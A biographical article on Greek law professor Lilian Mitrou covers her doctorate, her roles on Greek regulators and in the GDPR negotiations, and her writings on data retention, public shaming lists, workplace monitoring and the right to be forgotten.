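# Lilian Mitrou: her career and writings in data protection law

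## Who is Lilian Mitrou, and how did she come to data protection law?

Lilian Mitrou is a Greek lawyer and a professor at the University of the Aegean, where she teaches information law and data protection law. She belongs to the Department of Information and Communication Systems Engineering, on the island of Samos, so most of her students are future engineers. She has also served on two Greek regulators, the Hellenic Data Protection Authority (HDPA) and the National Council for Radio and Television, and has helped draft many of the country's laws on privacy and electronic government. In 2014 she chaired the working group in which EU governments were negotiating the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied directly in all member states since May 2018.

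Lilian Mitrou wrote her doctoral thesis on the bodies that supervise data processing in two European countries, according to the staff profile on the University of the Aegean's *Mitrou Lilian* page. She later joined the committee that prepared Greece's first data protection law, and then became a member of the authority that the law created.

### What data protection law covers

Data protection law sets rules for the use of personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Medical records, addresses, exam marks and phone locations all count, and the information need not be intimate or secret.

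That last point separates the field from older kinds of legal protection. Secrecy rules, such as a doctor's duty of confidence, prevent people from disclosing certain facts. General privacy law protects the home, family life and correspondence from intrusion, and people usually invoke it after an intrusion. Data protection law applies as soon as an organisation handles information about a person, whether or not anyone has suffered harm, and the organisation needs a legal ground to handle the information at all. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights accordingly lists two rights, respect for private life in Article 7 and the protection of personal data in Article 8.

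Suppose a shop takes a customer's address to deliver a sofa. The address isn't secret, since the neighbours know it. Under the GDPR, the shop must still keep it accurate and safe, delete it when it is no longer needed, and give the customer a copy on request. If the shop sells the address to a political party, it has probably broken the law, even though it revealed no secret.

In this example the shop is the "controller", the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data. Most of the legal duties fall on controllers. A software company that runs the shop's customer database on the shop's instructions is a "processor" and has fewer duties.

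Customers can rarely see what a controller does with their data, so legal rights would do little for them without someone to check. European law gives this job to a data protection authority, an independent public body that supervises how organisations use personal data. Under the GDPR, an authority hears complaints, can demand documents and enter premises, and can order a controller to stop using personal data. It can also impose fines, which for the most serious breaches can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

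The authority has to be independent because the state is one of the largest data controllers. In *Datenschutz gegen digitalen Autoritarismus*, Friedl and Rolfes (2024) call the state's power over data a central danger to citizens and their rights. They warn that authoritarian parties, once inside a German state government, could try to neutralise the authorities meant to prevent abuse of that power. Mitrou's doctorate was close to an old question in the field, which is how to build a supervisor that can stand up to the government that funds it.

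### Athens, Frankfurt and Spiros Simitis

Mitrou studied law in Athens, though the published profiles don't give the dates, and took her doctorate at the University of Frankfurt with a thesis dated 1993. Spiros Simitis supervised her there, according to the profile on Archimedes' *Lilian Mitrou* page.

Simitis (1934–2023) was by then the best-known data protection lawyer in Germany. Born in Athens, he studied law at Marburg, qualified for a professorship at Frankfurt and taught at Giessen. According to the obituary on Goethe University Frankfurt's *Forschungsstelle Datenschutz* page, he returned to Frankfurt in 1969 to take a chair in labour law, civil law and legal informatics, and founded a research institute for data protection there. The institute steadily attracted doctoral students and visiting researchers, many from abroad.

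The following year the state of Hesse, where Frankfurt lies, passed the world's first data protection law. Winfried Hassemer, who later served as the state's data protection commissioner, writes in *Über die absehbare Zukunft des Datenschutzes* that the Hessian government was determined to modernise the administration. Accounts of Simitis's part in the law differ. In *The life and legacy of a polymath*, Esser credits him with developing it. The Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities, writes in its *Nachruf auf Spiros Simitis* (2023) that he supported the drafting. Both texts are tributes, so the more modest wording is safer.

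Simitis was Hesse's data protection commissioner from 1975 to 1991 and kept his professorship throughout. In 1977 the West German government offered him the new post of federal commissioner. He refused because the cabinet had cut the planned staff from 32 to 20, which in his view was too few to carry out the inspections that supervision required.

Simitis's larger contribution was to treat data protection as a question of power. An employer that knows a great deal about its workers, or a state that knows a great deal about its citizens, can steer them, and they cannot easily find out what it knows. He had come to the subject partly through labour law, which starts from the inequality between the parties. According to Goethe University Frankfurt's summary, he believed the law had to limit imbalances of information, and the imbalances of power that follow from them, for the sake of the individual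 and of democracy. In 1983 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave this idea a constitutional basis when it recognised a right to "informational self-determination", a person's right in principle to decide on the disclosure and use of their own data. The judges added that independent commissioners were of considerable importance for making the right effective.

Simitis also carried these ideas beyond Germany. He headed the Council of Europe's expert committee on data protection from 1982 to 1986, and became a permanent adviser to the European Commission in 1988. He was therefore advising the Commission on what became the 1995 Data Protection Directive while Mitrou was finishing her thesis with him. Each EU member state had to write the directive into its national law.

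Two brothers named Simitis appear in Mitrou's biography, and they are easy to confuse. Spiros supervised her doctorate. His younger brother Costas, born in 1936, was prime minister of Greece from 1996 to 2004 and employed her as an adviser while in office. Costas had also studied law at Marburg and later taught it at the University of Athens, according to the Los Angeles Times obituary *Costas Simitis, former Greek prime minister and socialist leader, dies at 88* (2025). Mitrou's profiles call him "Prof. K. Simitis", after the Greek spelling of his first name.

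### The thesis on supervisory bodies

Mitrou's doctoral thesis, *Die Entwicklung der institutionellen Kontrolle des Datenschutzes* ("The development of the institutional control of data protection", 1993), compared the supervisory models and bodies of West Germany and France. "Institutional control" means supervision by a standing public body, as opposed to lawsuits by individuals or promises by the organisations that hold the data. Nomos published the book as the third volume of the Frankfurt Studies on Data Protection. Library catalogues list the author as Evangelia Mitrou, and the University of the Aegean's list of her books mistakenly marks her as the editor.

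Neither the catalogues nor the university's profile gives her conclusions, but the laws of the two countries she compared differed on nearly every point of design.

West Germany relied on a single commissioner, following the example of the state of Hesse. Hesse's parliament elected the first commissioner on 8 June 1971, on the state government's proposal, according to his first annual report (Hessischer Datenschutzbeauftragter, 1972). Under the federal law of 1977, the federal president appointed the person the government proposed, and parliament had no role. From 1991, the Bundestag, the federal parliament, elected the commissioner, still on the government's proposal.

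The federal commissioner could inspect federal agencies, look into their files and take up complaints from citizens. If the commissioner found a breach, he or she could lodge a formal objection with the responsible ministry, ask for a reply and tell parliament about the case. The commissioner could not order an agency to delete a file or shut down a database. Separate authorities, mostly part of the ordinary administration of each federal state, supervised private companies. Larger firms also had to appoint their own data protection officer.

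France's law of 6 January 1978 created a 17-member commission, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), which covered both the state and private business. Parliament supplied four members, the Economic and Social Council two, and the three highest courts two each. The presidents of the two chambers of parliament proposed two more for their knowledge of computing, and the government chose the other three. The members elected their own chair and took instructions from no one.

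The CNIL also stepped in at a different stage, because French public bodies generally had to ask for its reasoned opinion before they started automated processing of personal data. A negative opinion was close to a veto, since the government could override it only with the consent of the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court. For most purposes, private firms only had to declare their processing to the CNIL. The commission could inspect them, issue warnings and report offences to the prosecutor, but it could not fine anyone until a 2004 reform.

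The German commissioner advised and criticised, mostly once a system was running, while the French commission came close to deciding whether a public system could begin. The German commissioner could not issue orders, so an objection worked only if parliament or the press took notice. Prior review gave the French commission real influence, but it produced more paperwork each year as computers spread, and it covered little of what an agency did with a database after approval.

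Two years after the thesis, the Data Protection Directive drew on both traditions. Article 28 required every member state to have a supervisor with powers to investigate and to intervene, for instance by giving an opinion before processing began or by ordering a controller to erase data. The supervisor also had to act "with complete independence", and Germany and the European Commission disagreed about what that meant. The EU's own supervisor for its institutions, the EDPS (2008), argued that a clear answer from the Court of Justice would help authorities do their work well and bring national systems closer together. As Deutsches Institut für Menschenrechte's *Grundrecht auf Datenschutz* (2010) explains, the Court held in March 2010 that the German states could not place the authorities that supervised companies under government oversight, because the government might have its own interest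 in seeing the rules ignored.

The federal commissioner's office remained within the interior ministry until the start of 2016. It left following a law that the article *Datenschutzkontrolle auf Bundesebene unabhängiger und effektiver* (2015) describes as making the commissioner more independent of the agencies she supervised. Mitrou had chosen a question that remained unsettled in German law for another 23 years, and Friedl and Rolfes's warning suggests that even this settlement may not last on its own.

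The subject also had a practical side for a Greek lawyer, because in 1993 Greece had no general data protection law and so no authority to supervise one. Mitrou returned to the subject in a 1995 chapter on institutional control, published in a Greek volume on data security. In 1999 she edited a book on the new Greek data protection authority and joined the authority as a member.

### Teaching law to engineers

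It is unclear exactly when Mitrou joined the University of the Aegean, because its profile of her gives no date for her appointment or any promotion. The earliest dated connection between them in the profile is an EU project on internet voting, which ran at the university from 2001 to 2003.

The university dates from 1984 and has departments on six Aegean islands. Mitrou's department is in Karlovasi, on Samos, and in 2017 it belonged to the university's Polytechnic School. According to its postgraduate guide, the University of the Aegean's *Μεταπτυχιακός οδηγός σπουδών* (2017), the department aims to train people for responsible posts in information technology in business and government. The department has good reason to employ a lawyer, because these graduates will build or buy the systems that data controllers use.

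The current catalogue lists three undergraduate courses under Mitrou's name, each with 39 hours of lectures and no entry requirements. The sixth-semester course, described on the University of the Aegean's *Information Law* page, covers electronic contracts and signatures, copyright in software and databases, domain names and computer crime. The seventh-semester course is on data protection. According to the University of the Aegean's *Privacy and Data Protection Law* page, it should leave students able to spot weaknesses in the design and operation of information systems and work out improvements. This is an engineer's task, so the syllabus covers the GDPR alongside privacy-enhancing technologies and "data protection by design", the practice of building legal safeguards into a system from the start. The ninth-semester course, the University of the Aegean's *Regulatory and Social Issues in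 Information Society*, covers broader questions, including free speech online, trust, the social gap and the ethics of artificial intelligence. Mitrou has also put teaching material online. The University of the Aegean's *Έντυπο Καταγραφής Πληροφοριών και Συγκέντρωσης Εκπαιδευτικού Υλικού για τα Ανοικτά Μαθήματα* (2014), a form for its open-course programme, registers her third-year course on regulation in the information society.

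Her closeness to engineers shows in her publications as well, many of which she wrote with computer scientists.

In 2012 she joined the university's council, a governing body that a 2011 law had introduced at Greek universities. The profile doesn't say when she left, but the 2017–18 postgraduate guide lists only the senate and the rectorate as governing the university, so her term had probably ended by then.

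She also teaches postgraduates in and around Athens. At the Athens University of Economics and Business she is a visiting professor on programmes in information systems security, data science, business analytics and digital methods for the humanities. At the University of Piraeus she teaches on programmes in law and information technology and in digital systems security. The University of the Aegean's profile also lists a third visiting post, at Harokopio University, but other profiles do not. None of the profiles gives dates for these appointments.

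Mitrou is editor in chief of the *Technology and Communication Law Journal*, though no profile gives the year she took over. She is also president of the Institute for Privacy Law, Data Protection and Technology, a unit of the European Public Law Organization that advises and trains legislators, public bodies and companies. ELIAMEP's *Lilian Mitrou*, a profile from March 2025, lists her as a senior policy adviser at the think tank, which is based in Athens and works mainly on European and foreign policy.

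Archimedes, a Greek research unit for artificial intelligence, data science and algorithms, also lists her on its website, again without a starting date. Greece's national recovery plan and the EU fund the unit. According to its profile of her, her writing focuses on privacy, data protection, and the legal and ethical issues of artificial intelligence.

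## What did she do in Greek and EU public bodies?

Mitrou advised Costas Simitis on the information society, public administration and independent supervisory authorities throughout his time as prime minister, from 1996 to 2004, according to ELIAMEP. Her profiles do not describe any particular advice she gave.

Parliament created two independent authorities, the Greek Ombudsman and the HDPA, in 1997. In 2001 it revised the constitution to give five such authorities constitutional standing. Both regulators on which Mitrou served were among the five.

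### The first Greek data protection law

Mitrou also sat on the justice ministry committee that prepared Law 2472/1997, Greece's version of the Data Protection Directive. Parliament passed it on 26 March 1997, according to the plenary minutes, about a year and a half before the directive's deadline. In its explanatory report on the bill, the government wrote that computers were overturning older methods of management and control in the state and private business. It also described computers as tools for modernising the administration, so it wanted to expand their use as well as regulate it.

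The law gave the new authority strong powers. According to the English translation at UC Irvine, an organisation could keep data in identifiable form only for as long as its purposes required "in the Authority's opinion". The authority could also allow longer storage for historical, scientific or statistical work. Some controllers, including hospitals, needed a permit, and the authority could attach conditions to it. Of the two models in Mitrou's thesis, this was closer to the French one, which included prior review.

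In 1998 she described the law to German readers in the journal *Recht der Datenverarbeitung*, in an article whose title presents the Greek act as an example of a problem-free transposition of the directive. She had helped to write the law she was judging, but Greece had certainly been quick. Germany did not amend its federal law to match the directive until 2001. The Hellenic Data Protection Authority (HDPA) soon found gaps in the Greek law. It was unclear, for instance, whether people could use sensitive data to defend themselves before a disciplinary body. Parliament accepted all the authority's proposed corrections in 2001, according to the HDPA's annual report, *Ετήσια Έκθεση 2001* (2002).

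### The committee in Brussels

From 1998 to 2004 Mitrou represented Greece on the European Commission's committee "on the Protection of Individuals with regard to the Processing of Personal Data", according to her University of the Aegean profile. This was almost certainly the committee created by Article 31 of the Data Protection Directive, where government representatives voted on measures the Commission wanted to adopt. The profile gives no article number, and the description could also fit the Article 29 working party, an advisory body of national data protection authorities. But Mitrou started in 1998 as a "national representative", before she joined the HDPA.

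That committee mattered most for transfers of data outside the EU. The Commission had to consult it before declaring that another country protected personal data adequately. In May 2000 the committee approved Safe Harbor, which let American companies receive European data if they promised to follow a set of privacy principles. The European Parliament objected that the safeguards were too weak, and the Court of Justice struck it down in 2015. Mitrou's profiles do not record her position on Safe Harbor.

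### Alternate member of the data protection authority

Mitrou was an alternate member of the HDPA, although her profiles describe her as a member from 1999 to 2003. A presidential decree of 21 April 1999 appointed her, under the name Evangelia Mitrou, to replace the political scientist Nikiforos Diamantouros as the alternate of Nikolaos Alivizatos, a professor of constitutional law. She would normally take part in a decision only when Alivizatos could not. For example, he attended the sittings of 12 February, 19 March and 18 June 2001, and her name is not on the attendance lists for those days.

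She held this post while advising the prime minister, whose government the authority supervised. Her brief in his office covered independent authorities, including this one.

Besides handling complaints, the authority issued permits and gave opinions on bills, all with a small staff. The law provided for 13 auditors, but only eight of the posts were ever filled, and one auditor resigned in 2001. The authority's president, the retired judge Konstantinos Dafermos, had asked the justice ministry in July 2000 to fill the vacancies and was still waiting when the report came out. Requests from people to find out what the Schengen police database held about them rose from 128 in 2000 to 271 in 2001. Most came from Romanians, Albanians and Bulgarians.

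In February 2001, the Hellenic Data Protection Authority issued an opinion on DNA analysis after the justice minister asked for advice on a bill against organised crime. It said the police should analyse DNA only to establish identity, and only if the crime was a serious one listed in the law and evidence already pointed to a suspect. It also wanted judges to approve each test and the sample to be destroyed afterwards. The authority reports that parliament largely followed this advice.

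The authority also took up much smaller cases. In one, a teacher had confiscated a notebook in which a 14-year-old girl and a classmate were writing to each other during religious education, and the school kept it on file as evidence of their conduct. The authority accepted that the school could punish the girls for not paying attention, but ordered it to return the notebook and destroy any copies, because the harm of reading and filing a teenager's private notes far outweighed any good the punishment could do.

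### The identity card decision

The authority's best-known decision came on 15 May 2000, in Mitrou's second year. Greek identity cards then showed the holder's religion. In a chronicle of the affair for the journal *To Syntagma*, the constitutional lawyer Lina Papadopoulou (2000) traces the compulsory entry to the German occupation and a law of 1945. Parliament made the entry voluntary in 1986 and compulsory again in 1991. Neither law had practical effect, because the police went on issuing the old cards under a 1969 decree that required the entry. In 1993 a conservative government tried to make the entry voluntary again, but withdrew the proposal after objections from the Church and from members of every party in parliament.

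On 8 May 2000 the justice minister, Michalis Stathopoulos, reopened the matter in a newspaper interview. He argued that recording religion without the holder's consent already broke Law 2472/1997, which treats religious belief as sensitive data. He knew the law well because he had been one of the HDPA's first members.

A week later the authority went further than the minister had. It reasoned that the card's purpose is to prove who the holder is, and found six entries unsuitable or unnecessary for that: religion, fingerprint, spouse's name, occupation, nationality and address. It held that religion could not appear on the card even with the holder's consent. If the entry had been voluntary, an official could still have drawn conclusions from a blank line.

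Simitis told parliament on 24 May that new cards would omit religion. Two days later Archbishop Christodoulos, head of the Orthodox Church of Greece, promised a "relentless struggle" against the change, as the Associated Press' *Church Declares Relentless Struggle Against Government Decision on ID Cards* (2000) reported. The Church saw the issue as one of national identity. A spokeswoman described membership of the Orthodox Church as "part of being Greek", according to Christianity Today's *Greece’s Churches Divided Over Identity Card Data* (2000). Leaders of the minority churches supported the government.

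The government held that the state alone should decide the contents of a state document, and Simitis refused to discuss them with the archbishop. Christodoulos turned to mass rallies and a petition for a referendum, but no referendum followed. According to Papadopoulou, he chose these tactics because the archdiocese's own legal committee thought that even a voluntary entry was unconstitutional, so a lawsuit would probably fail. A pro-Church text published by Antibaro cites the will of more than three million citizens, in a country of about eleven million.

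Other opponents did go to court. In 2001 the full bench of the Greek Council of State held in *ΣτΕ (Ολ) 2281/2001* that the compulsory entry violated the constitution's guarantee of religious freedom. Over a dissent, however, the judges departed from the HDPA's decision by ruling that the cards could lawfully show nationality. A group of clerics and theologians then complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which declared the case inadmissible in *Sofianopoulos and Others v. Greece* (2002). According to WWRN's *Last bid to keep faith on IDs fails*, the court reasoned that recording beliefs on an official document could expose people to discrimination by the authorities or at work.

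The cards have not listed religion since. In 2019 the HDPA used similar reasoning to rule against schools keeping records of pupils' religion (Associated Press, 2019).

Mitrou's part in the decision is unclear. She would normally have voted on 15 May only if Alivizatos was absent, and her profiles don't record whether she attended. She was also an adviser to Simitis when he announced the change, but nothing in her profiles connects her with his statement.

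### Drafting at home and abroad

Between 1999 and 2004 Mitrou assessed bills for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The bills came from Central and Eastern European countries and covered data protection and public access to official documents. In 2001 she worked on similar reforms in Albania and what is now North Macedonia, and in 2006 she advised Bosnia and Herzegovina's justice ministry.

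She continued to draft legislation in Greece long after Simitis left office. The University of the Aegean says she contributed to more than ten laws and bills, on subjects from electronic prescriptions to the electronic tagging of suspects and convicts. She was usually one member of a committee, and ministers and parliament could change the committee's text, so no single clause can safely be attributed to her.

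Law 3471/2006 brought the EU's rules on privacy in electronic communications into Greek law. It protects the confidentiality of calls and messages, limits what telecoms companies may do with data about them, and restricts unsolicited advertising. According to Legal 500, the law is still valid, and its special rules take priority over the GDPR on certain matters.

Law 3917/2011, by contrast, required telephone and internet companies to store records of who contacted whom, when and from where, so that investigators could use them later. Mitrou sat on the committee that prepared it, although she criticised this kind of data retention in her academic work. An EU directive required Greece to pass such a law, but a drafting committee could still influence the safeguards.

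Mitrou worked for the interior ministry on Law 3861/2010, which created the programme known as Diavgeia ("clarity"). Under the programme, ministries and other public bodies must post their decisions online, including spending approvals and appointments. Most decisions have no legal force until the body has posted them. The drafters had to reconcile this with data protection, since a decision to hire or pay someone normally contains that person's name.

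### Chairing the GDPR talks in 2014

The European Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012. To become law, it needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments. Parliament adopted its position in March 2014 by 621 votes to 10. The governments were much further behind, and their officials were still going through the proposal article by article in DAPIX, the Council's working group on information exchange and data protection.

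Mitrou chaired the Council working group DAPIX while Greece held the Council's six-month presidency, from January to June 2014. The country holding the presidency supplies the chair of most working groups. The chair sets the agenda, listens to the delegations, and redrafts the disputed articles until enough governments can accept them. The text then goes to the ambassadors and finally the ministers. Because the chair must be neutral, someone else normally speaks for the chair's own country. According to ELIAMEP, Mitrou also headed the Greek delegation in the negotiations on the GDPR and its companion, the Law Enforcement Directive, which covers data used by police and criminal courts.

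In June 2014 the justice ministers, meeting in Luxembourg, reached what the Council calls a "partial general approach" on two parts of the regulation. The first was territorial scope, under which the regulation would bind companies outside the EU if they offered goods or services to people in the EU or monitored their behaviour there. The second was the chapter on sending personal data to countries outside the EU, a subject Mitrou knew from her years on the Brussels committee.

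The agreement was provisional, so ministers could reopen any part of it until they had settled the whole regulation. They did not authorise the presidency to start negotiating with Parliament. They had also failed to agree on the "one-stop shop", the plan for a company active in several countries to deal mainly with one data protection authority. The Council reached a full position only in June 2015, under Latvia's presidency, and the regulation became law in April 2016.

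Still, the rule on territorial scope stayed in the final text, and it is one of the main reasons American and Asian companies have to take the GDPR seriously. It is hard to tell how much of this was Mitrou's doing, because compromise drafts circulate in the name of the presidency.

### Greece's GDPR law

The GDPR applies directly, but it leaves some choices to each country through "opening clauses". A government may, for example, set the age at which children can consent to online services, or restrict some individual rights in the public interest. Countries also had to pass a national law to implement the Law Enforcement Directive by 6 May 2018.

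In June 2016 Mitrou became chair of the committee set up to draft the Greek legislation for the GDPR and the directive. The justice ministry published a draft, presumably the committee's work, for public consultation in February 2018. Parliament never voted on it, and Greece missed the deadline. In July 2019 the Commission decided to take Greece to the Court of Justice over the directive. A newly elected government then pushed a different bill through parliament in August, and Law 4624/2019 came into force on the 29th. The law came nearly 15 months after the GDPR began to apply, according to IAPP's *Greece incorporated GDPR data protection regulation into law*. It repealed most of Law 2472/1997.

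The new law's other drafters included Vagelis Papakonstantinou, a law professor in Brussels, according to LSTS, his research group there. Much of the text follows Germany's federal data protection act of 2017.

Mitrou discussed Law 4624/19 at a packed meeting of the Athens Bar Association in September 2019, according to the European Public Law Organization's *Event on the Law 4624/19 for the processing of personal data* (2019). In November she gave a detailed assessment of the law to Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group, which published it in EDRi's *Greece* (2019). Her article *Greece: The New Data Protection Framework* appeared in the *European Data Protection Law Review* in 2020.

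In the November assessment, she approved of the ban on using genetic data for health and life insurance. Without the ban, an insurer could charge more or refuse cover because a test showed a risk of future illness.

Her main objection was that the Greek exceptions to purpose limitation, the rule that an organisation may not collect data for one purpose and then use them for an incompatible one, were too wide and too vague. For instance, a private company may process personal data to prevent a threat to national or public security if a public body asks it to. Someone who gave their details to a phone company would have trouble predicting how they might be used.

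She also objected to the limits on individual rights. Article 23 of the GDPR lets countries restrict the rights to information, access, correction and erasure, but a law that does so must include specific safeguards. She thought the Greek legislator had used this permission extensively without fully providing the safeguards. She singled out a rule that lets a controller refuse a person's request to erase their data if it has reason to believe that erasure would harm that person's own legitimate interests. She concluded that, overall, Greece had used the opening clauses "not to enhance but to reduce the level of data protection".

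The Hellenic Data Protection Authority shared many of Mitrou's doubts about the law, though she was hardly a neutral critic, having chaired the earlier committee. The authority examined the law in its *Γνωμοδότηση 1/2020*, an opinion dated 24 January 2020. According to Legal 500, it expressed serious concerns about the law's compatibility with the GDPR and announced that it would not apply any provision that conflicted with the regulation. It is unusual for a regulator to announce this about its own country's statute, though EU law takes priority over national law. The statute remains on the authority's list of legislation in force.

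### The broadcasting council

In November 2016 Mitrou joined the National Council for Radio and Television (NCRTV), which licenses private broadcasters, monitors their programmes and can fine them. The government had already auctioned four national television licences, but in October the Council of State struck down the law behind the auction because the constitution reserves awarding such licences for the NCRTV. The parties in parliament then agreed on the new council members. The council ran its own tender and awarded five national licences in 2018.

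The council decides as a body, and her profiles don't link her to any particular decision. The length of her service is uncertain. ELIAMEP gives 2016 to 2023, while a 2026 interview with her refers to a five-year term. Both may be right, since members of Greek authorities often stay on until parliament chooses their successors.

### Her present policy posts

Mitrou now works on policy mainly outside the state, through ELIAMEP and the privacy institute she heads. The European Public Law Organization's *The Institute for Privacy Law, Data Protection and Technology (IPL)* lists lawyers, computer scientists and officials among the institute's members. One member, Papakonstantinou, helped to draft Law 4624/2019, and another, Konstantinos Lambrinoudakis, sat on the HDPA when it issued its critical opinion on the law.

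In May 2023 Greece's National Commission for Bioethics and Technoethics appointed her to an expert group that helps it prepare recommendations on the ethics of AI, according to the commission's *Appointment of High-Level Expert Group of Artificial Intelligence*. The group's other founding members include philosophers, doctors, AI researchers and the president of the Greek Patients' Association.

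## What has she argued about surveillance and privacy?

Mitrou has long argued that surveillance of people who are not suspected of wrongdoing damages democracy as well as privacy. She argued this most directly in book chapters published in 2008 and 2010, which criticized data retention, the compulsory storage of everyone's call and internet records. Yet she also helped to prepare Greece's data retention law.

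### Data retention

The EU adopted its Data Retention Directive in March 2006, eight months after the London bombings. It required phone and internet companies to keep records of communications, but not their content, for six months to two years. Police could ask for the records when investigating serious crime, which each country defined for itself.

In *Communications Data Retention and its Impact on Rights and Democracy*, a set of slides for her students, Mitrou argues that governments used the attacks of September 2001 to revive proposals that had previously stood no chance. She says they treated the attacks as proof that the police needed new powers.

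She also doubts the usual defence of retention, that companies store only the "envelope" of a communication and not its content. Online, the two are hard to separate, and she gives the example of a web address that includes the search terms "aids medical treatment". The directive did not require companies to keep the addresses of web pages, but her point also holds for ordinary phone records. A call to a cancer clinic followed by one to a lawyer who writes wills reveals a good deal, even if neither conversation is recorded.

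Her legal test is proportionality, which requires that a measure limiting a right be suitable for its aim, necessary to achieve it, and not excessive in scale or intensity. Police law traditionally directed the state's powers at a suspect or someone causing a danger, but data retention covers every subscriber. Governments had also not shown that retention was the only workable option. Mitrou concludes that retention is "so extensive as to be out of all proportion".

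The democratic part of the argument is that people change their behaviour when they think someone may look at their records later. They need some privacy to form opinions and relationships before they take part in public life, and anonymity lets them voice criticism they might otherwise keep to themselves. If they fear later scrutiny, some will avoid lawful contacts, such as with a journalist or a protest group. Lawyers call this a "chilling effect", and it can occur even if the police never open the file. She adds that freedom of movement includes moving without leaving a trace, and extends this to cyberspace. This argument is weaker because movement online is largely a metaphor, though mobile phone location records make it more literal.

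The Court of Justice struck down the directive on 8 April 2014 in *Digital Rights Ireland*, for reasons close to Mitrou's. The directive covered practically everyone, including people with no link to serious crime, and it did not require a court or independent body to approve access to the records. The Greek law professor Iglezakis (2014) defended the ruling against the charge of judicial activism.

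The judges accepted only part of her case, however. They agreed that retention served a legitimate aim, and based their decision on privacy and data protection without ruling on freedom of expression. The Court did not bring freedom of expression fully into its reasoning until 2016, in a case about Swedish and British retention laws.

The best argument against her position comes from criminal investigation. Detectives often don't know whose records they will need until after the crime, and by then a company may have deleted them. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave this argument some weight in 2010. It struck down the German retention law, but held that six months' storage could be constitutional with strict enough safeguards. The Court of Justice has also made exceptions, as *Recalibrating Data Retention in the EU* explains. Since 2020 the court has let governments order general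 retention for a limited time when they face a serious threat to national security, and it is more lenient about retaining internet addresses than call records.

The EU has still not settled the question. In 2025 the European Commission asked for views on new data retention rules for criminal proceedings. The American digital rights group EFF (2025) replied that any new measure must start from protecting fundamental rights.

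### Cameras and public naming

In Greece, the debate over surveillance was at first mostly about cameras. The state had bought more than 1,200 of them for the 2004 Athens Olympics, and many Greeks opposed their use afterwards, even for traffic control. In *From thought control to traffic control*, Samatas (2008) attributes this opposition mainly to memories of the police state. In a 2006 article, Mitrou reviewed court and HDPA rulings on video surveillance, and she later co-wrote a chapter on Greek attitudes to cameras.

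In November 2007 the HDPA's president and several members resigned after the police used cameras at a demonstration. Parliament then passed Law 3625/2007. Anthopoulos explains in *The Electronic Surveillance of Public Assemblies* that this law exempted all police data processing at public assemblies from data protection law. Mitrou's argument about anonymity is especially strong here, because people in a crowd normally expect nobody to be recording their names.

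The same law made it easier to publish the names of people facing criminal charges. From 2011 the tax authorities also had to publish the names of large debtors, and in January 2012 the finance ministry put more than 4,000 of them online. Mitrou had studied such disclosures for the interior ministry. She published a book on the subject in 2012, *The Publicity of Sanction or the Sanction of Publicity*, and a paper the following year.

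Publicity can itself be a punishment, but no judge decides how severe it should be or when it ends. The book's title refers to this legal problem. Samatas (2015), in *“Austerity Surveillance” in Greece under the Austerity Regime (2010−2014)*, quotes and summarises the paper at length. In Mitrou's account, the community takes part in the punishment by disgracing the offender, who may lose work, status and relationships. Online, the punishment may never end because of what she calls "the Internet's perfect and perpetual memory". People who are only under suspicion can suffer all this before a trial, or without one.

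In defence of the lists, Greece was close to bankruptcy and badly needed the tax, and shame may work where fines have failed, especially in a small town. Samatas doubts that shame does much to change offenders' behaviour, and adds that the lists mostly named people of modest means while the very rich kept their money offshore. In 2011 the HDPA stopped a much broader plan to post every taxpayer's income online and told the government to look for less intrusive measures.

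Later rulings by the European Court of Human Rights have largely supported Mitrou, though on narrower grounds. In March 2023 the court ruled against Hungary for publishing a tax debtor's name and home address. The judges objected that the Hungarian parliament had never properly considered whether it needed to publish so much, or how far the information would spread online, but they did not reject lists of tax debtors in principle.

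Three months later, the European Court of Human Rights decided *Case of Margari v. Greece* (2023), about a woman whose photograph and personal data the Greek authorities had published while she was facing criminal charges. The court found that Greece had violated her right to private life. She had received no warning and had no way to have the decision reviewed. The court awarded her no compensation because it considered the finding of a violation sufficient.

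### Monitoring at work

Mitrou is more willing to compromise about the workplace. In 2006 she and Maria Karyda, an information security specialist at the same university, wrote an article on employers who monitor their staff's use of computers. Employers have real reasons to do this, such as preventing leaks, and they own the computers. But employees don't give up their privacy when they arrive at work.

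According to the abstract on the University of the Aegean's website, Mitrou and Karyda turn basic principles of fair and lawful monitoring into a list of points for a company's policy on computer use. They also look at how ISO 17799, an international standard for information security, could help. This was a practical choice, since security managers already worked with the standard and were more likely to read it than a data protection statute. The two returned to the subject in a chapter, *Bridging the Gap between Employee Surveillance and Privacy Protection* (2010).

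A written policy is a weak safeguard because the employer writes it, and an employee who dislikes it can usually only leave. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of an engineer whose company had dismissed him after reading his messages, some of them to his brother and his fiancée. The company's rules banned private use of its computers, but the court held that a ban was not enough. It said the Romanian judges should have checked whether the engineer knew about the monitoring in advance, how far it went, and whether the company could have used a less intrusive method.

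That ruling fits the approach of the 2006 article well. Two years later, however, the same court accepted that a Spanish supermarket could secretly film its cashiers for a short time because it had good reason to suspect serious theft. Advance notice is therefore important, but the court does not always require it.

### The right to be forgotten

Mitrou's concern about permanent shame online led her to write about the right to be forgotten, the right to have old personal information erased or made harder to find. She and Karyda presented a paper on it in June 2012, after the European Commission had included the right in its proposal for the GDPR.

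Mitrou and Karyda, in *EU's Data Protection Reform and the right to be forgotten*, write that cheap storage and better search tools threaten to erode "societal forgetting". Most information about a person used to fade because keeping and finding it took effort, but now someone can copy and repost it in seconds.

The two ask whether the draft regulation was an adequate response. They treat the right to be forgotten as a mixture of old and new rules. This is accurate, since the 1995 directive already let people demand that a controller erase data it held unlawfully. They also look for technical ways to prevent permanent storage, because a legal right is of limited use once copies have spread. A website could, for instance, attach an expiry date to a photograph, but this would not affect copies already saved.

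In May 2014, while Mitrou was chairing the GDPR talks, the Court of Justice decided *Google Spain*. A Spanish man had complained that a search for his name brought up newspaper notices from 1998 about the sale of his property to pay social security debts. The Court held that Google had to remove such links if the information was no longer relevant and the public had no overriding interest in it.

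The ruling left the notices themselves online. Brimblecombe and Phillipson, in *Regaining Digital Privacy?*, stress that it covered only search results, while the GDPR has a more detailed right to erasure. Critics say the right threatens free expression because it lets people hide true and lawfully published facts. The GDPR therefore makes an exception where publication is necessary for freedom of expression and information. In 2019 the Court held that EU law does not oblige Google to remove links worldwide, so a determined reader can often still find them.

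### From the secret ballot to a technical requirement

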